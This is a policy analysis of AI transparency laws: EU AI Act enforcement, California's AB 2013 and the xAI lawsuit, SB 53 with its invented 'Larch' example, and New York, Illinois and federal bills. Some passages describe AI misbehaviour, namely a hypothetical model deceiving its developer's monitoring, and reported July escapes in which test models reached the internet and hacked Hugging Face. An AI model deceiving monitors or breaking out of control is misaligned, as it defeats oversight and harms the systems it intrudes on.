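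Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, examine models and order developers to correct problems. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

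The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The Office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about the duties that apply only to them.

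Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that these companies had not published the training data form or not answered informal questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for failing to reply.

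This puts pressure on developers that have published nothing. It is less clear what the Commission will do about those that published a vague summary and answered its informal questions. The AI Office can require corrections, and the missing domain lists would be an obvious place to start, since anyone can see that they are missing. Checking whether a completed list was accurate would be much harder.

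The number of summaries roughly doubled between early August and early December, from 39 to 80, but the number of models without one rose from 20 to 46, so the share missing a summary stayed at a little over a third. Developers release new models quickly, and the researchers may also have searched more widely, so these figures cannot show whether any particular company became more compliant.

### How developers on Hugging Face responded

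Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, hosts about three million models, many from individuals and small teams rather than large companies. In a study published in November 2026, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues looked at whether the Act had affected what these developers write about their work.

They collected every public model, dataset and demonstration app created on the site up to 2 September 2026, a month after enforcement began. They then searched the description pages (cards) for the Act's name or number, and two people classified the matches by hand. Only 1,394 of more than 4.2 million cards, or about one in 3,000, mentioned the Act in a relevant way. Among model cards alone, about one in 2,000 did.

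Of the 1,012 model cards that mentioned the Act, 955 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually a few sentences long. Some developers said they complied, while others told users in the EU that compliance was up to them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that the statements dealt more with who was responsible than with how anyone had met the rules.

The study measures how much developers on Hugging Face mention the Act, which is only loosely related to how many comply with it. Many of the cards describe datasets, apps or narrow models to which Article 53 does not apply, and a developer can publish a proper summary without mentioning the Act on the card.

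Some developers appear confused about which models are exempt. One claimed an exemption because its model was trained with less than 10^23 operations. That threshold comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model has no such cut-off. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also suspect that some developers rely on the open-source exemption without meeting its conditions, since many models on the site have no licence or documentation.

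Other users rarely allege violations. The researchers found only 15 discussions in which someone did, and one person, whom others reported several times for spam, had started ten of them.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues propose that Hugging Face automatically check whether a model needs documentation and offer its developer a template. This would probably help small developers who do not know what the law requires, but it would do little about companies such as OpenAI, which used the Commission's template and still left out the domains.

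## California's training data law and xAI's challenge to it

California also requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but its legislators said much less than the European Commission about how detailed these must be. *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), or AB 2013, lists twelve topics and calls for a "high-level summary". Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, has sued to stop the state from enforcing the law. In *xAI v. Bonta*, an analysis for the privacy association IAPP, William Simpson warns that the case could weaken transparency laws across the United States.

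### What AB 2013 requires

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, including individuals and government agencies. They must post the summary on their own website before offering the system to Californians, even for free. The law has no size threshold and no general exemption for open weights (*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, Popular AI newsletter, 2026).

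The law also covers systems released since 2022 and any update that materially changes how a system works. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026) point out in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* that the law therefore applies to companies that only fine-tune a model.

| | Topic | What the developer must state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources | The sources or owners of the datasets |
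| 2 | Purpose | How the datasets further the system's intended purpose |
| 3 | Size | The number of data points, which can be a general range |
| 4 | Types of data | The types of labels in labelled data, and the general characteristics of the rest |
| 5 | Intellectual property | Whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, or is all in the public domain |
| 6 | Purchases and licences | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets |
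| 7 | Personal information | Whether the datasets include any |
| 8 | Aggregate consumer information | Whether the datasets include information about groups of consumers that does not identify individuals |
| 9 | Processing | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and for what purpose |
| 10 | Collection dates | When the data was collected, and whether collection continues |
| 11 | First use | When the developer first used the datasets |
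| 12 | Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it (explaining why is optional) |

A developer can apparently answer several of these items with a yes or no. As with the EU template, an author will usually not learn whether the developer used her work.

The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, those whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in US airspace, and defence or national security systems available only to federal bodies. It has no exemption for trade secrets, whereas SB 53, California's later law on frontier models, lets developers redact them.

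AB 2013 does not set a penalty. In *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expects the Attorney General to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total would be far below the EU's maximum fines unless a court counted a great many violations. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the law.

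### What the companies posted

OpenAI's posting describes its systems together and sorts their data into broad groups: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says data collection began around 2018. OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-5.5 is more specific, since it covers a single model and names Common Crawl.

xAI posted its own summary on 30 December 2025, one day after it sued. Popular AI reports that it too names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. xAI told the court that this was a precaution and that the summary did not reveal any trade secrets.

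Anthropic and OpenAI both posted summaries without suing. Sokhansanj describes both summaries as high-level and general, especially OpenAI's. If the Attorney General accepts summaries like these, xAI will find it hard to argue that compliance would expose its secrets. But by January 2026, the Attorney General had not issued guidance on how much detail was enough.

### The lawsuit and the first ruling

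xAI sued the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, in federal court. In January 2026 it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop him from enforcing the law while the case continued. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers argued that California was taking its property without compensation, compelling it to speak, and enforcing a law too vague to follow.

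Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He agreed that xAI was entitled to sue, because it had disclosed only part of what the law might require and the state had not ruled out taking action against it. But he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its three claims, which it had to do to get an injunction. He did not rule that the law is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker explains in *When Courts Become the Regulator*.

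### Does the law take xAI's property?

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. xAI therefore had to show that it owned trade secrets and that AB 2013 would take them.

xAI said its secrets were the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. If a rival learned that xAI used a particular source, it could go and collect the same data. The motion gives the example of legal material: many developers might use the courts' own websites, but one that also used the legal site Justia might find something different there. To show that it protects this information, xAI described confidentiality agreements and limits on which staff can see the datasets and for how long.

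The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to sell its pesticides. It objected when Congress let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess rivals' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. But it found that disclosure could be a taking only for data that Monsanto had submitted as trade secrets between 1972 and 1978, when federal law promised to keep such data confidential. After 1978, Monsanto chose to submit data knowing that the agency could disclose it. The Court also declined to block the law, because Monsanto could sue for compensation.

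This precedent helps xAI more with Grok-1 and Grok-2, which it released before Governor Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, than with Grok-3 and Grok-4, which it released afterward. When it released the later models, xAI knew what it would have to disclose, even if it had collected some of the data before the signing. For the older models, Sokhansanj thinks the law's retroactive reach could strengthen xAI's claim. But California never promised to keep this information confidential, so even for those models xAI relies on general trade secret law.

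xAI is in a better position than Monsanto in one respect, because Monsanto got a government registration in return for its data, while nobody needs a registration to offer a chatbot in California. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which the government could make growers give up property.

xAI's more ambitious argument is that AB 2013 is a "per se" taking, in which the government appropriates property outright, as when it takes land for a road. The state then owes compensation however good its reasons are. xAI argued that a secret's owner has little left once everyone knows it. But Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no case in which anyone has won this argument about a trade secret.

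xAI's more conventional argument is that AB 2013 is a "regulatory" taking. In such cases, courts weigh the owner's economic loss, its reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action, including its public purpose. xAI cited *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients. The court thought the lists would make it much easier for rivals to work out the recipes.

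AB 2013 requires less detail than a recipe. For example, Hattingh says a developer with a new way of filtering data could disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. Hattingh also sees more public value in the summaries than xAI does. Collection dates can show where a model's answers may be out of date, and source information can help outsiders judge whether someone might have planted harmful material in the data. Hattingh concedes that disclosure to a regulator might meet some of this need.

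Bernal did not have to settle most of this, because xAI had not shown that a trade secret was at stake. PPC Land reports that xAI acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. The company did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

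xAI could make a stronger claim by identifying a particular dataset or method, explaining how it differs from what others in the field know, and showing which of the twelve topics would force the company to reveal it. For example, xAI might show that it had licensed an archive unknown to its rivals, and that topic 1 required it to name the owner. It could ask to file these details under seal to avoid making them public. Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets.

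### Does the law compel speech?

The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak, even when the government only wants them to state facts. Courts apply a stricter or more lenient test depending on the kind of speech.

| Test | When it usually applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate the content of non-commercial speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
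| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product or service | The duty is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome |

In *Zauderer*, a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to add that they might still owe court costs. Many American disclosure rules depend on the lenient test used in that case, but two later rulings have made it less certain when courts will use it. In 2018, the Supreme Court refused to apply it to California's requirement that pregnancy centres display notices about abortion services, because abortion is controversial. In 2024, as Lawfare describes, the Ninth Circuit appeals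 court blocked a California law requiring social media companies to report on their content moderation, after applying strict scrutiny.

xAI wanted strict scrutiny for AB 2013 too. It argued that the state was trying to influence what models say, because a legislative analysis of the bill mentioned biased data and the law exempts some kinds of system. Sokhansanj thinks the point about exemptions is weak and adds that the law does not require developers to report on bias. Bernal found that the passage about bias came from a trade union federation's advocacy rather than from the law or any legislator.

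According to PPC Land, Bernal decided that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information about a product they might use. He relied on a 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling on an Oregon drug-pricing law, and applied intermediate scrutiny rather than *Zauderer*. xAI had argued that no consumer could usefully judge a model from information about its training data, which Bernal said strained credulity. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patients' notes, for instance, might well want to know whether the developer trained it on medical text.

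This was still xAI's strongest claim. Bernal left open whether California could achieve its aim with a less demanding rule. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his conclusion that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", which is less than the likelihood of success it needed to show.

### Is the law too vague?

The Constitution's due process guarantee requires laws to give fair notice of what people must do. xAI complained that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and that a developer cannot tell whether a high-level summary should be 100 words or 100 pages long. The twelve topics are also only a minimum, so a company could cover them all and still not know whether it had complied.

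Bernal noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. He also said that a list of requirements can give fair warning without being exhaustive. He did not decide whether a developer that licenses another company's system, or builds it into its own, must describe the data behind that system, because xAI had not said that it used any such system. The answer could matter a great deal to a start-up that builds on a model without having seen its training data.

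### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The district court has paused its own proceedings in the meantime, and developers must still publish their summaries. The appeal is only about the preliminary injunction, so even a ruling for xAI need not settle whether the law is constitutional.

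In May, xAI argued that the only interest California had put forward was "consumer curiosity", and that this was not enough to justify the law, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). It later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes Bonta's reply that information to help consumers choose between AI systems is "classic commercial speech". The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supported California, arguing in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

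There is some tension between California's defences. Its lawyers answer the property claim by saying that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to publish. They answer the speech claim by saying that the summaries help people compare AI systems. But summaries as general as OpenAI's and xAI's are of little use for comparing them, and if the state demands more detail, xAI's property claim becomes stronger. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

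In its speech argument, xAI wants courts to apply *Zauderer* only to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or at most to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj thinks that if they agree, long-standing rules about finance, health and the environment could also be open to challenge. The property claim threatens fewer laws, because many, including SB 53, already let companies withhold trade secrets.

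### What a list of datasets leaves out

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even a detailed list of datasets would not make developers accountable. It would show what a developer used but not why, and the reasons determine whose data ends up in a model and who suffers when something goes wrong. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own web crawlers, but outsiders do not know how they select pages. Orr cites research showing that such selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Two developers could therefore both truthfully report using public web pages, even if one had collected far less material in, say, Swahili than the other.

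The twelve topics include some of the reasons Orr wants, since developers must explain how their datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned the data. But developers can leave out most of the decisions themselves.

| Decision | Nearest topics in AB 2013 | What a developer can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting data | Sources and purpose (1 and 2) | How it chose pages and what it rejected |
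| Filtering data | Processing (9) | The rules it used, how much it removed and whose writing that was |
| Labelling data | Types of labels (4) | Who did the labelling and what instructions they had |
| Creating synthetic data | Synthetic data (12) | Which model produced it, and why |

For example, a developer could cover the ninth topic by writing that it removed toxic text to make its model safer. Readers of the summary would have no way to find out whether the filter also removed harmless posts in which gay people describe their own lives. A crude filter might do this because such posts can contain words that other people use as insults.

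Orr also objects that developers usually write documentation after the fact, turning a messy series of choices into a tidy account that hides where they could have chosen differently. Developers would have to record their decisions as they made them, since rewording the twelve topics would not fix the problem.

Orr is less convincing on the value of knowing what is in a dataset. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on her drawings does not need to know xAI's reasons. According to Popular AI, the summaries may give her the name of a dataset and a range of dates to check, but not a searchable list of works. A more detailed list would help her, even if it were of little use to a researcher studying bias.

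The information Orr wants would also be the hardest for a state to make developers publish. Hattingh explains that companies can claim trade secrecy more easily for specific methods, such as a developer's exact rules for selecting and filtering data, than for general descriptions. If a state required developers to publish those rules, xAI could point to a concrete trade secret, which its first claim lacked. The state could more easily defend a requirement to show the rules to a regulator in confidence.

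## State laws on safety frameworks and test results

California's second disclosure law, SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026 and covers the dangers of AI models rather than their training data. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and a company that breaks its own framework can be penalized. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. But SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell anyone when two of its models escaped from a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face.

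### Who SB 53 covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other later training. A model that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 3 × 10^25 in post-training crosses the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

Anyone who starts training such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts toward that threshold, so a large company cannot avoid these duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

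The law is mainly about catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
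- evading the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice would not meet this definition.

### One release under SB 53

Suppose Larch, an invented company with revenue of $2 billion a year, starts training a model, and the training will use 3 × 10^26 operations. Larch must publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it identifies dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The law does not specify which abilities are too dangerous or which tests Larch must run.

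In March, Larch's engineers begin using the model to write code. Larch's framework must explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house and before releasing it. Every three months, Larch sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. Larch also lets an outside group test the model. This testing does not count as deployment, so Larch does not have to publish anything about the model yet.

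Larch releases the model in June and must publish a transparency report by the same day. Every frontier developer has to state seven basic facts, such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. As a large developer, Larch must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in its system card. The summaries don't have to be detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

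In August, Larch discovers that the model has been deceiving Larch's monitoring software. If this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, Larch must report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, Larch would have to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. In September, Larch decides to drop one of its safety tests, so it must publish the revised framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

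If Larch fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of revenue, compared with the EU's ceiling of 3%. SB 53 sets no fine for frontier developers below the revenue threshold, even though they must also publish the seven basic facts and report incidents.

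### The redaction rule

A developer can redact its published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must keep the unredacted text for five years.

For example, Larch's tests might show that the model can correct a mistake that amateurs often make when growing a virus. Larch could remove the details and state that it had left out part of a biological test because publishing that part might help an attacker. Readers would at least know that the test existed.

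Larch does not need anyone's approval for the redaction and does not have to send the state the full text. The five-year rule is therefore useful mainly if the Attorney General later sues and wants to see what Larch removed. A developer that redacts too much takes little risk unless someone has reason to challenge the redactions.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues in *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* that transparency reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities and be expensive to produce. The redaction rule addresses much of the concern about exposure but not the expense.

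### Why California chose this design

SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. A month after the report came out, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was expanding SB 53 to draw on the report's recommendations. Wiener had also written SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

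According to the report, developers lose little by publishing information their rivals already know. A rival might know roughly how Larch tests for biological risks because it has hired some of Larch's former staff, while legislators and the public do not know. Publishing an outline of the tests would inform them without helping the rival much.

This argument works well for safety frameworks. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily, although not all reported consistently or in enough detail. The argument works less well for test results, because rivals can learn something new from them about a model's abilities. However, SB 53 requires only summaries of the results.

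### Models used only inside the company

The public learns much less about internal use. Only officials who need the quarterly summaries can see them, and the summaries are exempt from California's Public Records Act. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give legislators a yearly report on incidents, with the companies' names removed, but the law requires no such report on internal use.

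There are good reasons for some secrecy, but SB 53 requires less disclosure than Charnock and colleagues propose. They would give the public a summary and regulators the sensitive details. SB 53 gives the regulator only a summary, and the public only the framework's general account of how the company manages internal use.

SB 53 also does not require developers to tell regulators how an internal model relates to their public ones, so an official could read Larch's summary without learning whether the model was a minor variant of the company's current product or far more capable.

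The developer can also propose a different, reasonable reporting schedule. It must summarise "any assessment" of internal risk, so a company that makes few assessments may have little to send.

### How New York and Illinois differ

John Bailey's comparison for AEI identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common elements of the three states' laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. All three laws use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

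| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended in 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Outside checks | Developer states how far outside evaluators took part | Developer states how far outside evaluators took part | Yearly independent audit as well |
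| Main difference from the others | First to take effect | Dedicated oversight office | Compulsory audit |

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also said fines could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and publish annual reports. Its staff could specialize in this work and compare companies from year to year, whereas California gave the work to an existing agency that mainly handles emergencies.

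Confidential reports to one state may not reach officials in another. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share the reports securely through a platform that financial regulators already use.

New York dropped its own audit requirement after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Much of the technology industry also lobbied against the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not. The Illinois House nevertheless passed it unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

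Even in Illinois, if Larch's framework promises one biological test, an auditor can check that Larch ran it but need not object that a careful company would have run five. Large developers will also have time to prepare, because their framework and audit duties start a year after the whistleblower rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

All three states let developers meet some state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In California this option covers only incident reporting, and the Office of Emergency Services must first approve the federal standard. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the federal government may still challenge some state AI laws, and that it is unclear how far the provisions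 on federal standards would protect them.

### The first year of SB 53

Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, and four months later a watchdog group accused the company of breaking it.

In its safety framework, OpenAI committed to assigning each new model a tier from one to three for each of four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges at least three violations of SB 53.

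OpenAI did assess these models under a separate policy, its Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the highest rating, "critical", for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says OpenAI does not assess loss of control under this policy. OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements.

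Outsiders can see that the system cards omit the tiers, but not whether OpenAI's staff assigned them privately. An auditor of the kind Illinois will require could find out. Without one, resolving the dispute depends on the Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties. The dispute may also discourage developers from making specific commitments, because OpenAI would have been harder to accuse if its published framework had been vaguer.

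Another weakness is SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI itself disclosed the incident, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. California officials said the hack did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

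The threshold is high. SB 53 requires a report in only four situations:

- someone gains access to a model's weights or alters them, and a person dies or is injured
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

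The last of these comes closest to the July escape, but breaking into another company's computers is not enough by itself to require a report. If a model stole a hospital's records, its developer would not have to report the theft if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived the developer.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

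In *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. They still consider SB 53 a critical first step. Their judgement carries some weight, but they are not entirely disinterested, because one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the California Report and now works at Anthropic, and another now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

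### Should companies write their own rules?

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan and Forlini that it is "totally up to" companies "to choose what the rules are." A company could set its danger thresholds so high that no model reached them and still comply with SB 53 by describing them accurately.

The state also does not routinely check whether companies keep their promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents, and large developers must give those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer in another department who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's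 general whistleblower law.

The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, in which companies disclose information and the public makes its own judgement. Disclosure lets investors avoid a company's risks by refusing to buy its shares, but it gives people who dislike Larch's biological safeguards no similar way to avoid an epidemic if those safeguards fail.

The main defence of the state laws is Bailey's point that fixed standards would soon become outdated. Singer and colleagues add that acting too early can entrench bad policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. They want disclosure to provide evidence for better rules later.

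The first year gives this defence some support, because legislators themselves wrote the rule that missed the July escape. They defined a reportable incident mainly by deaths, injuries and very large losses, and that definition proved too narrow within seven months of taking effect. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but the law does not require it to review the definition of an incident.

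A standard need not set thresholds that will soon be outdated. For instance, a state could require developers to test a model for loss of control before using it extensively in-house, and to have an outsider check the work, without naming a particular test. Developers could improve the test as the technology changed, but they would still have to test for that risk.

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reports that California's governor told state agencies in September to develop safety regulations. His office announced their recommendations in November (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report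 more kinds of incidents, and the state could order an emergency shutdown or limit recursive self-improvement.

These are still recommendations, but Newsom has signed two laws that would help carry them out. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence.

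## A proposed federal disclosure law

Developers that operate across the United States face disclosure laws that differ by state. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that companies have asked for a single federal rule instead. One candidate is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8094. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to decide what companies must disclose about very popular or powerful models.

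Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill in March 2026, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. LegiScan's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) showed no further action as of the end of August. None of the committee's 54 members had cosponsored the bill by June, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* (2026). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

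### Which models the bill covers

The bill applies to companies and nonprofits that offer the use of a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model that usually has at least a billion parameters. The model must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, the economy, public health, consumers or civil rights
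- it has more than 10 million users a month, including people who use it through other companies' products
- people download it more than 10 million times a month
- its training used more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning by the company.

The state laws on frontier models rely on computation, so the user condition would bring in models that those laws don't cover. For example, a homework helper with 30 million users a month would meet the user condition even if it took only 10^24 operations to train, a hundredth of the computation threshold. A chemistry model that took 4 × 10^26 operations to train and had 50,000 users, all of them professional researchers, would meet only the computation condition. H.R. 8094 would cover both models because it requires a model to meet just one of the conditions.

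The two tests address different dangers. Computation roughly indicates how capable a model is, and so whether one person could do great harm with it. The number of users indicates how many people a model's ordinary faults could affect. If the homework helper gives wrong answers about medicines, it could hurt many people without being especially capable.

However, before releasing a model, a developer knows how much computation it used but has no users to count. The bill calls for disclosure "before commercial deployment", but the homework helper might reach millions of children before the user condition applied to it. The bill also does not define "user", so if a hospital group used a model to write letters to 11 million patients, the FTC would have to decide whether to count the patients or only the staff.

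Probably none of the four conditions would apply to models that a company keeps to itself, because the bill covers only those who offer a model for others to use. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, were still in internal testing.

### What companies would disclose

The FTC would have a year to write the rules, which would take effect 90 days later. The rules would have to cover at least the information in the middle column of this table.

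| Subject | What the company must disclose | What the bill leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A "sufficiently detailed" summary of sources and collection methods, a broad description of size and make-up, and procedures for managing the data | Whether to name datasets or websites |
| User data | Whether and how it collects and keeps data when people use the model | Whether it trains later models on that data |
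| Training method | Nothing specific | How it trained the model, including post-training |
| Evaluations | Results on public or industry benchmarks, and the model's precautions with risky questions | Which benchmarks to use, and whether others can repeat the tests |
| Known risks | Intended purposes, foreseen limitations and risks, and procedures for monitoring and responding to incidents | Whether to report particular incidents |
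| Computation | Information on the computing power used to train and run the model | Whether to give exact figures |
| Standards | Efforts to follow a federal risk framework, a similar standard or a developer's own specification for its model | Whether it must meet any of them |
| Basic facts | Version, release date, past changes, languages and the latest date its training data covers | How much detail to give about past changes |

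*Beyer, Lawler, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, the sponsors' announcement from Rep. Don Beyer's office, includes "how the model is trained" among the subjects for disclosure, but the bill's list has no such item. Beyer told Bloomberg Government that the sponsors did not want companies to give away "their secret sauce, their algorithm, their math". The FTC might be able to ask for more, since the list is a minimum. But a company could cover every item on it without explaining which answers it rewarded during post-training.

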